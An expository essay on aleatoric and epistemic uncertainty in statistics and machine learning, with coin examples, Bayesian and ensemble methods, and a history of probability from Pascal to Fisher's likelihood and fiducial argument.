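# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning

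## Two reasons a prediction can be uncertain

Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in predictions. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, a die) comes from chance in the outcome, while epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) comes from something the predictor does not know. Most predictions carry some of both, and a single probability does not show how much of each.

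Suppose one coin is known to be fair, while a second could have any bias and has never been tossed. The natural probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2 for both, because the first lands heads half the time and nothing favours heads over tails for the second. Tossing the coins gives information only about the second, since the first is already known to be fair. If each coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses, the prediction for the first should stay at 1/2, because the eight heads were luck, but the prediction for the second should rise to 3/4 (by a calculation given below).

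### Noise or ignorance, irreducible or reducible

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give the usual definitions in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a survey that much of the later literature draws on. Aleatoric uncertainty is variability due to inherently random effects, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance on the part of whoever is predicting. They illustrate ignorance with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be exactly as unsure of the answer as of the result of a coin toss, but can look the word up in a dictionary. They therefore describe epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part of the total and aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part.

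That addition brings in a second distinction. The first is whether uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance, and the second is whether it can be reduced. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan et al., 2023) treats source and reducibility as separate axes, and it is easy to find cases where the two distinctions classify the same uncertainty differently.

Better information can remove some apparent randomness. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, point out that anyone who could measure a fair die's starting position and every rotation could predict the roll. Similarly, if two classes of object overlap on the one feature measured, no classifier can separate them in the overlap, and the remaining uncertainty looks like noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which a second feature separates the classes completely.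 Baan and colleagues note that when annotators write different responses to the same prompt, people call the variation noise in the data, yet clearer guidelines can reduce it. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, note that radioactive decay is different because its randomness is a matter of physical law in standard quantum mechanics, so no richer model can remove it.

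Some ignorance, however, remains no matter how much data the learner collects. The following example adapts a construction from *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026). A drawer holds a coin that has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The learner must determine which, but can only toss a different, fair coin. Even a million tosses give no information about the coin in the drawer, though one look at it would settle the question. The learner's uncertainty is entirely due to ignorance, yet more data of the available kind never reduces it. Whether it counts as epistemic therefore depends on whether one defines epistemic uncertainty as ignorance or as uncertainty that more data can reduce, and researchers still dispute which definition to use.

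The kind of uncertainty can also change while the probability stays the same. In *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes asking people for the probability of heads before he flips a coin, then flipping it, peeking at the result, covering it and asking again. Most people hesitate and then repeat "50–50". Their uncertainty was aleatoric before the flip, but afterwards it is entirely epistemic, because the result is settled and they just haven't seen it. A guide from the University of Dundee makes the same point with a roulette wheel and adds a second player. Both players turn their backs while the croupier spins, and only one is told that the number is even. They now have different amounts of epistemic uncertainty about the same result. Epistemic uncertainty depends on the information a person or model has, so we can't say how uncertain an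 outcome is without saying for whom.

The term "reducible" also confuses physicists. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give "statistical" as a synonym for aleatoric and "systematic" for epistemic. This looks backwards to a particle physicist, according to the physics review *Machine Learning* (2025), because running the same experiment for longer reduces the statistical uncertainty but not the systematic uncertainty. Researchers in the two fields are describing different quantities. After a thousand tosses of a coin, the error bar on its bias is small, but the next toss is as random as the first. Haußmann and colleagues therefore class the shrinking error bar as epistemic, since it concerns an estimate of a parameter, and keep "aleatoric" for the randomness of each event.

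### The same idea in machine learning

Most of the work on the distinction in machine learning concerns *supervised learning*, in which a learner receives examples, each consisting of an input $x$ and an outcome $y$, and must predict $y$ for new inputs. The input might be a patient's record and the outcome whether the patient has sepsis. Of two patients with identical records, one may have sepsis and the other not, so the most anyone can know from the input is the *conditional distribution* $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each outcome given that input. Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the spread of this true distribution, and epistemic uncertainty as all other uncertainty in the prediction.

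The two common measures of spread are variance and entropy. *Variance* is the average squared distance of the outcome from its mean. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable the outcome is, in bits. For a coin that lands heads with probability $\theta$, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0,

$$\mathrm{Var} = \theta(1-\theta), \qquad H = -\theta\log_2\theta-(1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta).$$

A fair coin has variance 0.25 and entropy 1 bit, the most a coin can have. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has variance 0.09 and entropy 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has zero variance and zero entropy. The decision that a prediction serves can determine which measure to use. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. If the task is to name a number and the penalty is the squared error,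 the best action is to name the mean, and the expected loss is the variance. If the task is to state probabilities and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the best action is to report one's actual beliefs, and the expected loss is the entropy.

A learner cannot observe $p(y \mid x)$ directly, so it searches a *model class*, a family of candidate models such as all straight lines or all networks of a certain shape. Each member is specified by its *parameters*, such as the slope and intercept of a line or the weights of a network. The learner's lack of knowledge has two sources. The class may contain no model that matches the truth, which statisticians call *misspecification*. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the term *model uncertainty* for uncertainty about whether this is the case. Even if the class is adequate, there may be too little data to show which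 member is best, which they call *approximation uncertainty*. More training data reduces approximation uncertainty but not model uncertainty.

Bayesian statistics represents ignorance about parameters with probabilities. The learner starts with a *prior*, its probabilities for the parameter values before it sees any data. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood (the probability of the observed data under each value) and rescales to get the *posterior*. For the untossed coin, a common prior is uniform, with every bias $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally plausible. After eight heads and two tails, the posterior is proportional to $\theta^8(1-\theta)^2$, and its mean is 9/12, the 3/4 given above.

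To predict, the learner averages the models' predictions, weighting each by its posterior probability. With $D$ for the data, this gives the *predictive distribution*:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta .$$

Averaging is also where the two coins become indistinguishable. For the untossed coin the weights are uniform, and for the fair coin all the weight $\delta_{1/2}$ sits on the single value 1/2, so the probabilities of heads are

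$$\int_0^1 \theta \cdot 1\, d\theta \;=\; \tfrac12 \;=\; \int_0^1 \theta\, \delta_{1/2}(d\theta).$$

Both predictive distributions have variance 1/4 and entropy 1 bit. *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (2010) explains that the predictive distribution mixes aleatory uncertainty about the outcome with epistemic uncertainty about the parameter. The average can even be a number that the learner knows is wrong for the coin. Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability* describes a coin that is certainly biased, but in an unknown direction. If its chance of heads is either 0.1 or 0.9, and both are equally plausible, the prediction is their average, 1/2, which cannot be the coin's actual chance of heads.

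The coins differ in their distributions over $\theta$ before averaging. Such a distribution is called a *second-order distribution* because it is a probability distribution over probabilities. For the fair coin it is a spike, and for the untossed coin it is flat, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Ten tosses with eight heads reduce the standard deviation to 0.12, and a thousand tosses with eight hundred heads reduce it to 0.013. After the thousand tosses, the learner is nearly sure that the coin lands heads about 80% of the time, but the entropy of the next toss is still 0.72 bits, practically all of it due to chance. If the thousand tosses had split evenly, the entropy would have been 1 bit, the same as before the first toss, even though nearly all the uncertainty about $\theta$ would be gone. The total entropy therefore doesn't show how much a learner has learned. To find that out, one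 has to separate the part due to ignorance from the part due to chance, usually with a quantity called mutual information.

A large neural network has too many parameters for the posterior to be computed exactly. A popular substitute is an *ensemble* of several networks trained separately, often from different random starting weights. If five networks all give heads a probability of 0.5, the case resembles the fair coin. If they give 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the average is the same but the networks disagree, and practitioners interpret that disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. According to the physics review, researchers still debate whether such an ensemble approximates Bayesian averaging or is an alternative to it.

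### What people want the distinction for

The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), which classifies customer reviews and other texts, recommends letting the model decide when both uncertainties are low. When the model is unsure about a text that people would find clear, the paper recommends collecting labels for more texts like it. When the model is confident that a text is ambiguous, the paper recommends sending it to human reviewers, who may legitimately disagree about the label. More labels would not help with such a text, but new measurements might. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, mentions adding features to $x$ as a way to reduce uncertainty that people call irreducible.

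The case with the clearest experimental backing is *active learning*, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled next. Gruber and colleagues cite experiments by Nguyen and colleagues (2022) in which labelling examples with high epistemic uncertainty improved the model more than labelling random examples or those with the highest entropy. Adding examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help, as one would expect from the example of the two coins.

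A language model acting as an assistant also has to choose where to get missing information. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026), the assistant should look up a missing order number, because this is a fact, but ask the user which colour they want, because this is a preference. The paper calls the first uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. These labels refer to the source of the uncertainty, not to whether it can be reduced, since one question to the user removes the "aleatoric" kind. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Piatrashyn et al., 2026) explains that confusing the two causes problems because searching cannot reveal what a vague request meant, and users may not know the facts that a search would find. According to *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026), existing methods for making a language model decline to answer do not distinguish an ambiguous question from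 a gap in the model's knowledge, and most of them compare a single confidence score with a threshold.

There is a serious objection to all this, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman attribute it to Bayesians. If someone must act now, once, the source of the uncertainty is irrelevant. The algebra bears this out. Let $u(a,y)$ be the value of taking action $a$ when the outcome is $y$. The expected value of the action, averaged over both the parameters and the outcomes, is

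$$\int \sum_y u(a,y)\,p(y \mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta \;=\; \sum_y u(a,y)\,p(y \mid x,D),$$

and on the right-hand side $\theta$ has gone. Someone who must call one toss, and cares only about the average payoff, should treat the two coins identically. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) prove a matching result for a risk-neutral agent in a known environment: the distribution of the unknown state, given what the agent has observed, is all that the agent needs.

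Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept the point for forced decisions and reply that many decisions are not forced. A classifier can refuse to answer, a doctor can order another test, and a learner can ask for more labels. Suppose a wrong call costs 1 and a right one costs nothing. The expected cost then depends on what the caller can find out first:

| Before calling the toss | Fair coin | Untossed coin, uniform prior |
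|---|---|---|
| Call at once | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| See one earlier toss of the same coin | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Learn the coin's exact bias | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The objection holds in the top row but not in the others, where an extra toss of the second coin is worth up to 1/6 and an extra toss of the first is worth nothing. The same reasoning applies to asking an expert. Piatrashyn et al. give the standard rule, which is to defer a case to the expert when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. If the expert knows the bias of every coin, the rule is to defer on the untossed coin when the cost of asking is below 1/4, and never to defer on the fair coin when asking has any cost.

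Bayesian decision theory can accommodate all of this. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds abstention to the possible actions, with a penalty for the information gained by abstaining. But to decide whether to wait for more evidence, the decision-maker has to forecast how that evidence would change the prediction, and the predictive distribution for a single outcome does not contain that forecast.

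The distinction can matter even for a forced decision if the decision covers many outcomes. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021), on simulations of physical systems, gives the value of gathering information as one reason to separate the two kinds of uncertainty and robustness as another, since a plan that looks good on average may do badly if one uncertain assumption is wrong. Suppose someone must bet on heads for the next hundred tosses of one coin. Both coins give fifty heads on average, but the fair coin has a standard deviation of 5 heads, so a ruinous run is very unlikely. Every total from 0 to 100 is equally likely with the untossed coin, because its unknown bias affects all hundred bets.

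## Chance, belief and Fisher's likelihood, 1654 to 1962

The mathematics of probability began with a problem about bets. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters on how two players should divide the stakes if they have to stop a game early. Suppose the first player to win three tosses of a fair coin takes everything, and one player leads by two wins to one. The other player would have to win the next two tosses, which has probability 1/4, so the leader should get 3/4 of the stakes. In *Uncertain Inference*, the statistician R. A. Fisher (1936) thought such calculations were new because they were exact. The players can work out precisely how uncertain the result is, even though they can't know who would have won.

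In *The Emergence of Probability* (1975), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that probability had two sides from the start. The side he called aleatory concerns the stable frequencies that coins and dice produce in the long run, and the side he called epistemological concerns how strongly someone should believe a statement given the evidence.

Pierre-Simon Laplace thought that chance was only a matter of ignorance. In an 1814 essay he imagined an intellect that knew the position of every particle and every force acting on it. It could calculate the whole future and would not need probability. If Laplace is right, even a fair coin has no aleatoric uncertainty in the strict sense, and people assign heads a probability of 1/2 only because they lack the information to predict the toss.

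### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti also held that probability is only a degree of belief, but he did not need to assume that the world is deterministic. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, quotes his slogan, "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". On this view, it is hard to see what people learn about when they toss a coin to find its bias, since the coin has no chance of its own. De Finetti's representation theorem is an answer to this problem.

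A person regards a series of tosses as *exchangeable* if they give the same probability to any two sequences with the same number of heads, whatever the order. De Finetti proved that if this holds for a series that could go on for ever, the person's probability for any particular sequence with $k$ heads in $n$ tosses must have the form

$$P = \int_0^1 \theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,dF(\theta),$$

where $F$ is a single probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. The person therefore bets exactly like someone who thinks the coin has a fixed chance $\theta$ of heads, does not know it, and has beliefs $F$ about it.

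If $F$ is uniform, the sequences HHT, HTH and THH each have probability 1/12, whereas someone sure that the coin is fair gives each of them 1/8. Exchangeable tosses need not be independent. With a uniform $F$, the probability of heads is 1/2 on the first toss but 2/3 on the second if the first was heads, so the person learns from the first toss. The condition that the series could go on for ever also matters. If someone deals two cards in random order, one marked H and one marked T, the orders HT and TH are equally likely, so the deals are exchangeable, but no $F$ reproduces them. Two heads are impossible, so $\theta$ would have to be 0, but then two tails would be certain.

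The formula is the predictive distribution of Bayesian statistics in another form, and it contains both kinds of uncertainty. The factor $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$ describes tosses with a known chance, and $F$ describes doubt about the chance. De Finetti obtained both from a judgement that the order of the tosses doesn't matter, without first assuming that a physical chance exists.

De Finetti's theorem is compatible with both the existence and the non-existence of chances. A realist about chance can argue that people usually judge tosses exchangeable because the same coin, tossed the same way, gives every toss the same chance. A follower of de Finetti can reply that the judgement requires only that there be no reason to treat the tosses differently. Radioactive decay is a harder case for de Finetti because its randomness is built into physical law.

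Fowlie defends de Finetti's view in a dispute among particle physicists. Some theories agree with experiment only if their parameters are very finely adjusted, and physicists often object that such values are improbable. Fowlie argues that the probabilities in these arguments are degrees of belief, so physicists need not suppose that a random process chose the parameters. In one example, a computer program prints either 0 or 1, and it might calculate the 10,000th binary digit of pi or draw on a physical source of randomness. A user who cannot look inside is uncertain either way. If the program is random and the user knows only that it prints 1 with long-run frequency $f$, the user should believe to degree $f$ that the next output will be 1. Fowlie concludes that probabilities always express belief, even where randomness causes the uncertainty.

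The two kinds of uncertainty remain distinct despite that conclusion. On a second run, the pi program prints the same digit again, but the random program may print a different one. In de Finetti's terms, the user's $F$ for the pi program puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1, while the $F$ for a random program with $f=1/2$ puts all its weight on 1/2. People who disagree about whether chance exists can still agree on this difference, because it affects how they bet on repeated runs.

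### Samples and imaginary populations

Fisher started from frequencies instead. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Fisher (1922) treated any set of data as a random sample from a "hypothetical infinite population" of all the results that the same causes could have produced. If the chance of throwing a five is one sixth, then exactly one sixth of an infinite number of throws, with the die in its original condition, would be fives, though no finite number of throws has to match this fraction. Fisher complained that statisticians used the same word, such as "mean", for both the true value in the population and the estimate calculated from the sample, and he blamed much of the confusion in the subject on this habit.

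Fisher divided the statistician's work into three problems. *Specification* is choosing the mathematical form of the population, *estimation* is calculating its unknown parameters from the sample, and *distribution* is working out how much such estimates vary from sample to sample. A wrong specification corresponds to Hüllermeier and Waegeman's model uncertainty, and error in the estimates corresponds to their approximation uncertainty.

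The weak point in Fisher's account is the choice of population. He repeats an example from the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, in which English people died at a higher rate in Madeira than in England, but those with tuberculosis died at a higher rate in England. Whether moving to Madeira raises a person's chance of dying therefore depends on whether the population is all English people or only those with tuberculosis. Fisher answered that the statistician must use all the relevant information, but then the chance depends on what information is available. In *Theory of statistical estimation*, Fisher (1925) concedes that the idea of an infinite hypothetical population needs a more precise logical definition. He later moved much closer to de Finetti's view. By 1955, according to Zabell (1992) in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument*, he was describing the populations behind significance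 tests as products of the statistician's imagination.

### Likelihood

A statistician has to reason backwards, from a known sample to an unknown population. Bayes and Laplace did this by assigning probabilities to the possible populations, a method that Fisher's contemporaries called *inverse probability*. For a coin with unknown bias $\theta$, the usual prior was uniform.

Fisher objected that whether a prior is uniform depends on the scale. One can describe the same coin by an angle $\varphi$, where $\sin\varphi = 2\theta-1$, and a person who knows nothing about $\theta$ knows nothing about $\varphi$ either. But a prior that is uniform in $\theta$ gives probability 0.10 to $\theta$ below 0.1, and a prior that is uniform in $\varphi$ gives it 0.20. After eight heads in ten tosses, the posterior means are 0.750 and 0.773. This gap is small and would shrink with more tosses, but Fisher objected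 in principle to deriving definite and conflicting probabilities from supposedly complete ignorance.

Zabell traces Fisher's hostility to priors partly to a personal quarrel with the statistician Karl Pearson, whose team had reworked one of Fisher's methods with a prior of its own. Fisher protested that the team's calculation turned a sample correlation of 0.600 into an estimate of 0.462, almost exactly the value they had assumed to be most probable before seeing any data.

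Fisher's replacement was *likelihood*. For $x$ heads in $n$ tosses, the likelihood of a bias $\theta$ is proportional to the probability that a coin with this bias would give the observed result:

$$L(\theta) \propto \theta^x(1-\theta)^{n-x}.$$

The likelihood is largest at $\hat\theta = x/n$, the observed proportion of heads. A coin has the same likelihood whether it is described by $\theta$ or by $\varphi$. According to Edwards (1997), in *What Did Fisher Mean by “Inverse Probability” in 1912–1922?*, Fisher introduced the method of choosing the best-fitting value in 1912, defined likelihood in 1921 and first used the name "maximum likelihood" in 1922.

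Only ratios of likelihoods have a meaning, so Fisher suggested setting the largest to 1. The result is the *relative likelihood*,

$$R(\theta) = \frac{L(\theta)}{L(\hat\theta)}.$$

After 5 heads in 10 tosses the best-fitting bias is 0.5. The relative likelihood of a bias of 0.7 is

$$R(0.7) = \frac{0.7^5\times 0.3^5}{0.5^{10}} = 0.84^5 \approx 0.42.$$

A coin with bias 0.7 would produce this sample 42% as often as a fair coin would, so the sample is weak evidence against the biased coin. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the ratio is $0.84^{50}$, or about 0.00016, which means a fair coin would produce that sample about 6,000 times as often as the biased one.

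The 0.42 is a relative likelihood, not a 42% probability that the bias is 0.7. After the ten tosses, every bias between 0.32 and 0.68 has a relative likelihood above 1/2, so the relative likelihoods cannot add up to 1. One can add the probabilities of two biases to get the probability that the coin has one or the other. Fisher (1930), in *Inverse Probability*, compares the likelihood of one or the other to "the stature of Jackson or Johnson", which is undefined until someone specifies which man is meant. Fisher (1925), in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, describes likelihood as a measure of "our order of preference among different possible populations".

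Likelihoods can be converted into probabilities only with further information, and Fisher did not object to this when the information was real. Suppose the coin came from a box in which half the coins are fair and half have a bias of 0.7. After 5 heads in 10 tosses, the probability that this coin is biased is $0.42/(1+0.42)$, or 0.29. If nine tenths of the coins in the box are biased, the probability is 0.79 after the same tosses. The relative likelihood is 0.42 in both cases because it depends on the tosses, not on the mix of coins in the box.

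Likelihood is attractive as a measure of ignorance because it requires no prior. Before the first toss of an unknown coin, every possible bias has a relative likelihood of 1, however the bias is parameterized. Senge and colleagues later based a classifier's measure of epistemic uncertainty on relative likelihood. But likelihood has two drawbacks that a prior would avoid or at least expose. It gives no single probability for the next toss, because it provides no weights for averaging over the possible biases. The best candidate also always has a relative likelihood of 1, even if it fits the data poorly. If ten tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails, a fair coin still has a relative likelihood of 1 among coins whose tosses are independent, though the pattern suggests that the tosses are not independent.

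### Information and the size of the sample

As the tosses accumulate, the likelihood forms a narrower peak around the best value. Fisher measured the sharpness of this peak by what statisticians now call *Fisher information*. If $f(x\mid\theta)$ is the probability of one observation, the information it carries about $\theta$ is, on average,

$$I(\theta) = -\,\mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial^2}{\partial\theta^2}\log f(x\mid\theta)\right].$$

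The second derivative measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves. If the log-likelihood is nearly flat, neighbouring values of $\theta$ fit the observation almost equally well. In large samples, the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is $1/\sqrt{nI(\theta)}$.

For $n$ tosses with $x$ heads, the log-likelihood is $x\log\theta + (n-x)\log(1-\theta)$, and its second derivative is

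$$-\frac{x}{\theta^2}-\frac{n-x}{(1-\theta)^2}.$$

On average $x$ equals $n\theta$. Substituting this gives $-n/\theta - n/(1-\theta)$, which simplifies to $-n/[\theta(1-\theta)]$. The information in one toss is therefore $1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}.$$

For the two samples above, with the bias estimated at 0.5, the quantities come out as follows:

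| | 5 heads in 10 | 50 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood of a bias of 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.00016 |
| Biases with relative likelihood above 1/2 | 0.32 to 0.68 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| Fisher information in the whole sample | 40 | 400 |
| Standard error of the estimated bias | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Estimated variance of the next toss | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ninety more tosses cut the standard error by two thirds but do not change the variance of the next toss. In modern terms, the first four rows concern epistemic uncertainty and the last row concerns aleatoric uncertainty.

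The formula also links the two. The numerator $\theta(1-\theta)$ is the variance of a single toss, so the squared standard error is the noise divided by the number of observations. A less noisy coin therefore takes fewer tosses to learn about. One toss carries 4 units of information at a bias of 0.5 and 11 at 0.9. Someone who misjudges the noise will also misjudge how uncertain they are about the coin's bias.

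The estimate is 0.5 in both columns, so it shows none of this on its own. Fisher made the general point that even the best possible summary of the data must be accompanied by the sample size before anyone can tell how reliable it is. He called this kind of additional information *ancillary information* and wrote that it "never modifies the value of our estimate; it determines its precision".

More data does not help every method of estimation. Fisher imagined a point at unit distance from a straight line, with other lines drawn through the point in random directions. The task is to estimate the place on the first line nearest to the point, using only the places where the random lines cross it. Averaging 100 crossings is no more accurate than using a single crossing, because lines nearly parallel to the first one cross it very far away and dominate the average. The median of the same 100 crossings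 does reduce the ignorance, with a standard error of about 0.16, close to the 0.14 that the information formula gives as the best achievable in large samples.

### Measuring noise by repetition

A coin's bias determines the variance of its tosses, so an estimate of the bias also gives an estimate of the variance. But two fields can have the same average crop yield and very different variation from plot to plot, so an experimenter has to measure that variation separately.

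Fisher met this problem at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. *Principles of Plot Experimentation in Relation to the Statistical Interpretation* (Fisher, 1932) describes a 1910 trial there in which researchers treated an acre of wheat uniformly and harvested it in 500 small plots. Even after smoothing, yields ranged from about 27 to 37 bushels per acre. If an experimenter had fertilised one plot and left another alone, the soil could easily have accounted for the difference between them. Webster and Lark (2018) report that some older trials had this defect, so nobody could estimate the effect of the fertilisers alone.

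Fisher's remedy was *replication*, giving each treatment to several plots. Replication makes the average for each treatment more accurate. It also shows how accurate that average is, because plots with the same treatment can differ only through error. In a note on *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), Fisher recalls that experimenters had somewhat confused these two aims.

The arithmetic that goes with replication is the *analysis of variance*. If $y$ is a yield, $\bar y$ the average of all the yields, and $\bar y_g$ the average of the $n_g$ plots in group $g$, then

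$$\sum (y-\bar y)^2 \;=\; \sum_g n_g(\bar y_g-\bar y)^2 \;+\; \sum_g\sum_{y\in g}(y-\bar y_g)^2 .$$

The total variation splits exactly into variation between groups and variation within them. A later chapter of Fisher's *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925) works through an example with 20 strips of mangolds, a root crop. All the strips had received the same treatment, but Fisher shuffled 20 cards to assign five imaginary treatments to four strips each, so any difference between the "treatments" had to come from the soil.

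The total sum of squares was 289,766, of which 58,726 lay between the treatments and 231,040 within them. To compare these, one divides each by its *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent differences it contains. The five treatment averages have 4 degrees of freedom, and the twenty strips around those averages have 15. The results, about 14,700 and 15,400, are close, as one would expect if the treatments had no effect. The square root of the second is 124.1, the estimated standard error of a single strip. Ignoring the treatment labels, the estimate from all 20 strips is 123.5. Averaging four strips halves the standard error of a treatment's average to about 62, but individual strips vary as much as before.

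Fisher then divided the same land into four blocks of five neighbouring strips and placed each treatment once in every block, at random. He could now subtract the differences between blocks, which reduced the remaining variance to about 55% of its earlier value. Nearly half of what the first analysis counted as random error had been differences between parts of the field, which the new analysis separated from the noise by using the position of each strip.

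Fisher also considered an arrangement in which the treatments ran ABCDE, then EDCBA, and so on. On this field it would have given smaller errors than the random layout. He rejected it because the differences between strips with the same letter might not represent the errors in comparing different letters, so the experimenter would have had no reliable way to estimate how accurate the result was.

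Repeated measurements can also separate noise from the error of a badly chosen model. In another of Fisher's examples, a biologist had counted the facets in the eyes of fruit flies raised at nine temperatures, with many flies at each, and Fisher asked whether a straight line could describe the effect of temperature. Of the total sum of squares of 16,202, the line accounted for about 11,974, the departures of the nine averages from the line for 396, and variation among flies at the same temperature for 3,832. The departures had only 7 degrees of freedom, so they came to 57 per degree of freedom, against 4.7 for the variation among flies at the same temperature. Chance could hardly have produced departures that large, so the straight line must be wrong.

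That conclusion would have been impossible with only one fly at each temperature. The departures from the line and the variation among flies would have formed a single residual, with no way to tell how much of it came from each. Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when a dataset has only one label for each input, and some now collect several.

### Fiducial probability

Likelihood ranks the possible values of a parameter but gives none of them a probability. In 1930 Fisher thought he had found a way to give them probabilities, still without a prior, and he called these probabilities *fiducial*.

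Suppose a measurement $X$ has a normal distribution around an unknown value $\mu$, with a standard deviation of 1. Whatever $\mu$ is, $X$ exceeds $\mu+1.645$ in 5% of samples, which means that $\mu$ lies below $X-1.645$ in 5% of samples. From a measurement of 10, Fisher concluded that $\mu$ has a 5% probability of lying below 8.355. Repeating this step for every percentage gives the whole fiducial distribution of $\mu$, which here is normal and centred on 10. In general, if $F(t,\theta)$ is the probability that a statistic falls below $t$, and it decreases steadily as $\theta$ rises, the fiducial density of $\theta$ is $-\partial F(t,\theta)/\partial\theta$.

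Fisher's example was a correlation of 0.99 in a sample of four pairs. He calculated that the true correlation had a 1 in 20 probability of being below about 0.765. The argument requires a continuous statistic. It gives only inequalities for coin tosses, because the number of heads is always a whole number.

Zabell finds little in the 1930 paper that statisticians would dispute today. The statement that the limits fail in 5% of samples is correct, and Jerzy Neyman soon made it the basis of his *confidence intervals*. The dispute was over the last step, where the number 10 replaces $X$. *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* (Neyman, 1956) shows how such a replacement can go wrong. Let $Y$ be the number of heads in two tosses of a fair coin. The probability that $Y=1$ is 1/2. If both tosses land heads and we replace $Y$ with 2, the statement becomes "the probability that 2 = 1 is 1/2", which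 is nonsense. For Neyman, the 95% describes how often the method succeeds and does not apply to the particular interval a scientist has calculated.

When Spiegelhalter covers a coin that has already landed, people still say "50–50", which also turns a frequency into a belief about one settled case. But they have seen nothing that bears on the result, whereas a scientist has seen the data, which may contain clues about whether this interval misses the true value.

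If two measurements can each fall anywhere within 1/2 of an unknown value, with equal probability, the interval between them contains the value half the time. But if the measurements are more than 1/2 apart, they must lie on opposite sides of the value, so the interval certainly contains it. If they are only 0.01 apart, the interval contains it about 1% of the time. Reporting 50% belief would be absurd in either case.

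In 1956 Fisher tried to rule out such cases. He now argued that a fiducial probability was legitimate if the scientist could not recognise any subset of cases in which the frequency was different. He asserted that no such subset existed for the standard problem of estimating an average when the noise level is also unknown. Zabell points out that Fisher offered an intuition rather than a proof. In 1963, a year after Fisher's death, Robert Buehler and Alan Feddersen found a recognisable subset in that problem.

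Fisher ran into other difficulties when he treated his distributions as ordinary probabilities. In the example with the normal measurement, suppose that the true $\mu$ is 0 and the scientist wants to estimate $\mu^2$. Squaring the fiducial distribution gives a distribution for $\mu^2$ whose lower 5% limit is always above zero. The claim that $\mu^2$ exceeds this limit should be right in 95% of samples, but it is wrong in all of them. In 1936 the statistician Maurice Bartlett found a related failure in Fisher's method for comparing two averages with different unknown noise levels. The resulting tests did not have the error rates they were supposed to. Fisher eventually replied that repeated sampling was irrelevant, but Zabell shows that he had used it to define fiducial probability in 1930.

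Dennis Lindley criticised the fiducial argument from the Bayesian side in 1958. He proved that, for a single parameter, the fiducial distribution agrees with some Bayesian posterior only if a change of scale turns the parameter into a shift of the data, as $\mu$ is above. The matching prior is then uniform on that scale, the kind of assumption Fisher had called arbitrary. In other problems, using the fiducial distribution from one set of data as the prior for the next can give a different answer from analysing both sets together.

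Historians disagree about how far Fisher changed his mind. Savage (1976), in *On Rereading R. A. Fisher*, found that his views as a whole developed steadily and coherently. Zabell makes a convincing case that the fiducial argument is an exception, calling it Fisher's "one great failure". Until 1953 Fisher's textbook stated that fiducial and inverse probabilities differ in logical "content". The next edition changed the word to "basis", with no sign that the doctrine had changed. Fisher was franker in private, telling Savage, "I don't understand yet what fiducial probability does".

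Statisticians kept pursuing Fisher's aim after his argument failed. Donald Fraser rebuilt the argument as "structural" inference, and Arthur Dempster stopped requiring a single probability. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, Dempster's method gives the next toss a lower probability of heads, $k/(n+1)$, and an upper one, $(k+1)/(n+1)$. These are 0 and 1 before any tosses, 0.45 and 0.55 after 5 heads in 10, and 0.495 and 0.505 after 50 in 100. The gap between them measures ignorance without a prior, which is close to what Fisher wanted. More recent work on "confidence distributions" keeps Fisher's set of limits for every percentage but interprets them as Neyman did, by how often the method succeeds.

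### Influence and resemblance

*How Ronald Fisher Became a Mathematical Statistician* credits Fisher's 1922 paper with the modern idea of a family of distributions labelled by parameters, and counts 57 uses of the word "parameter" in it. Neyman and Egon Pearson adopted this framework for their theory of hypothesis tests, and the Bayesians who revived inverse probability later in the century also adopted it. Machine-learning researchers use notation descended from it when they write $p(y\mid x,\theta)$ and ask how much the data reveal about $\theta$. Stigler argues in *Fisher in 1921* that Fisher's 1922 paper owed a considerable and unacknowledged debt to a challenge from Karl Pearson.

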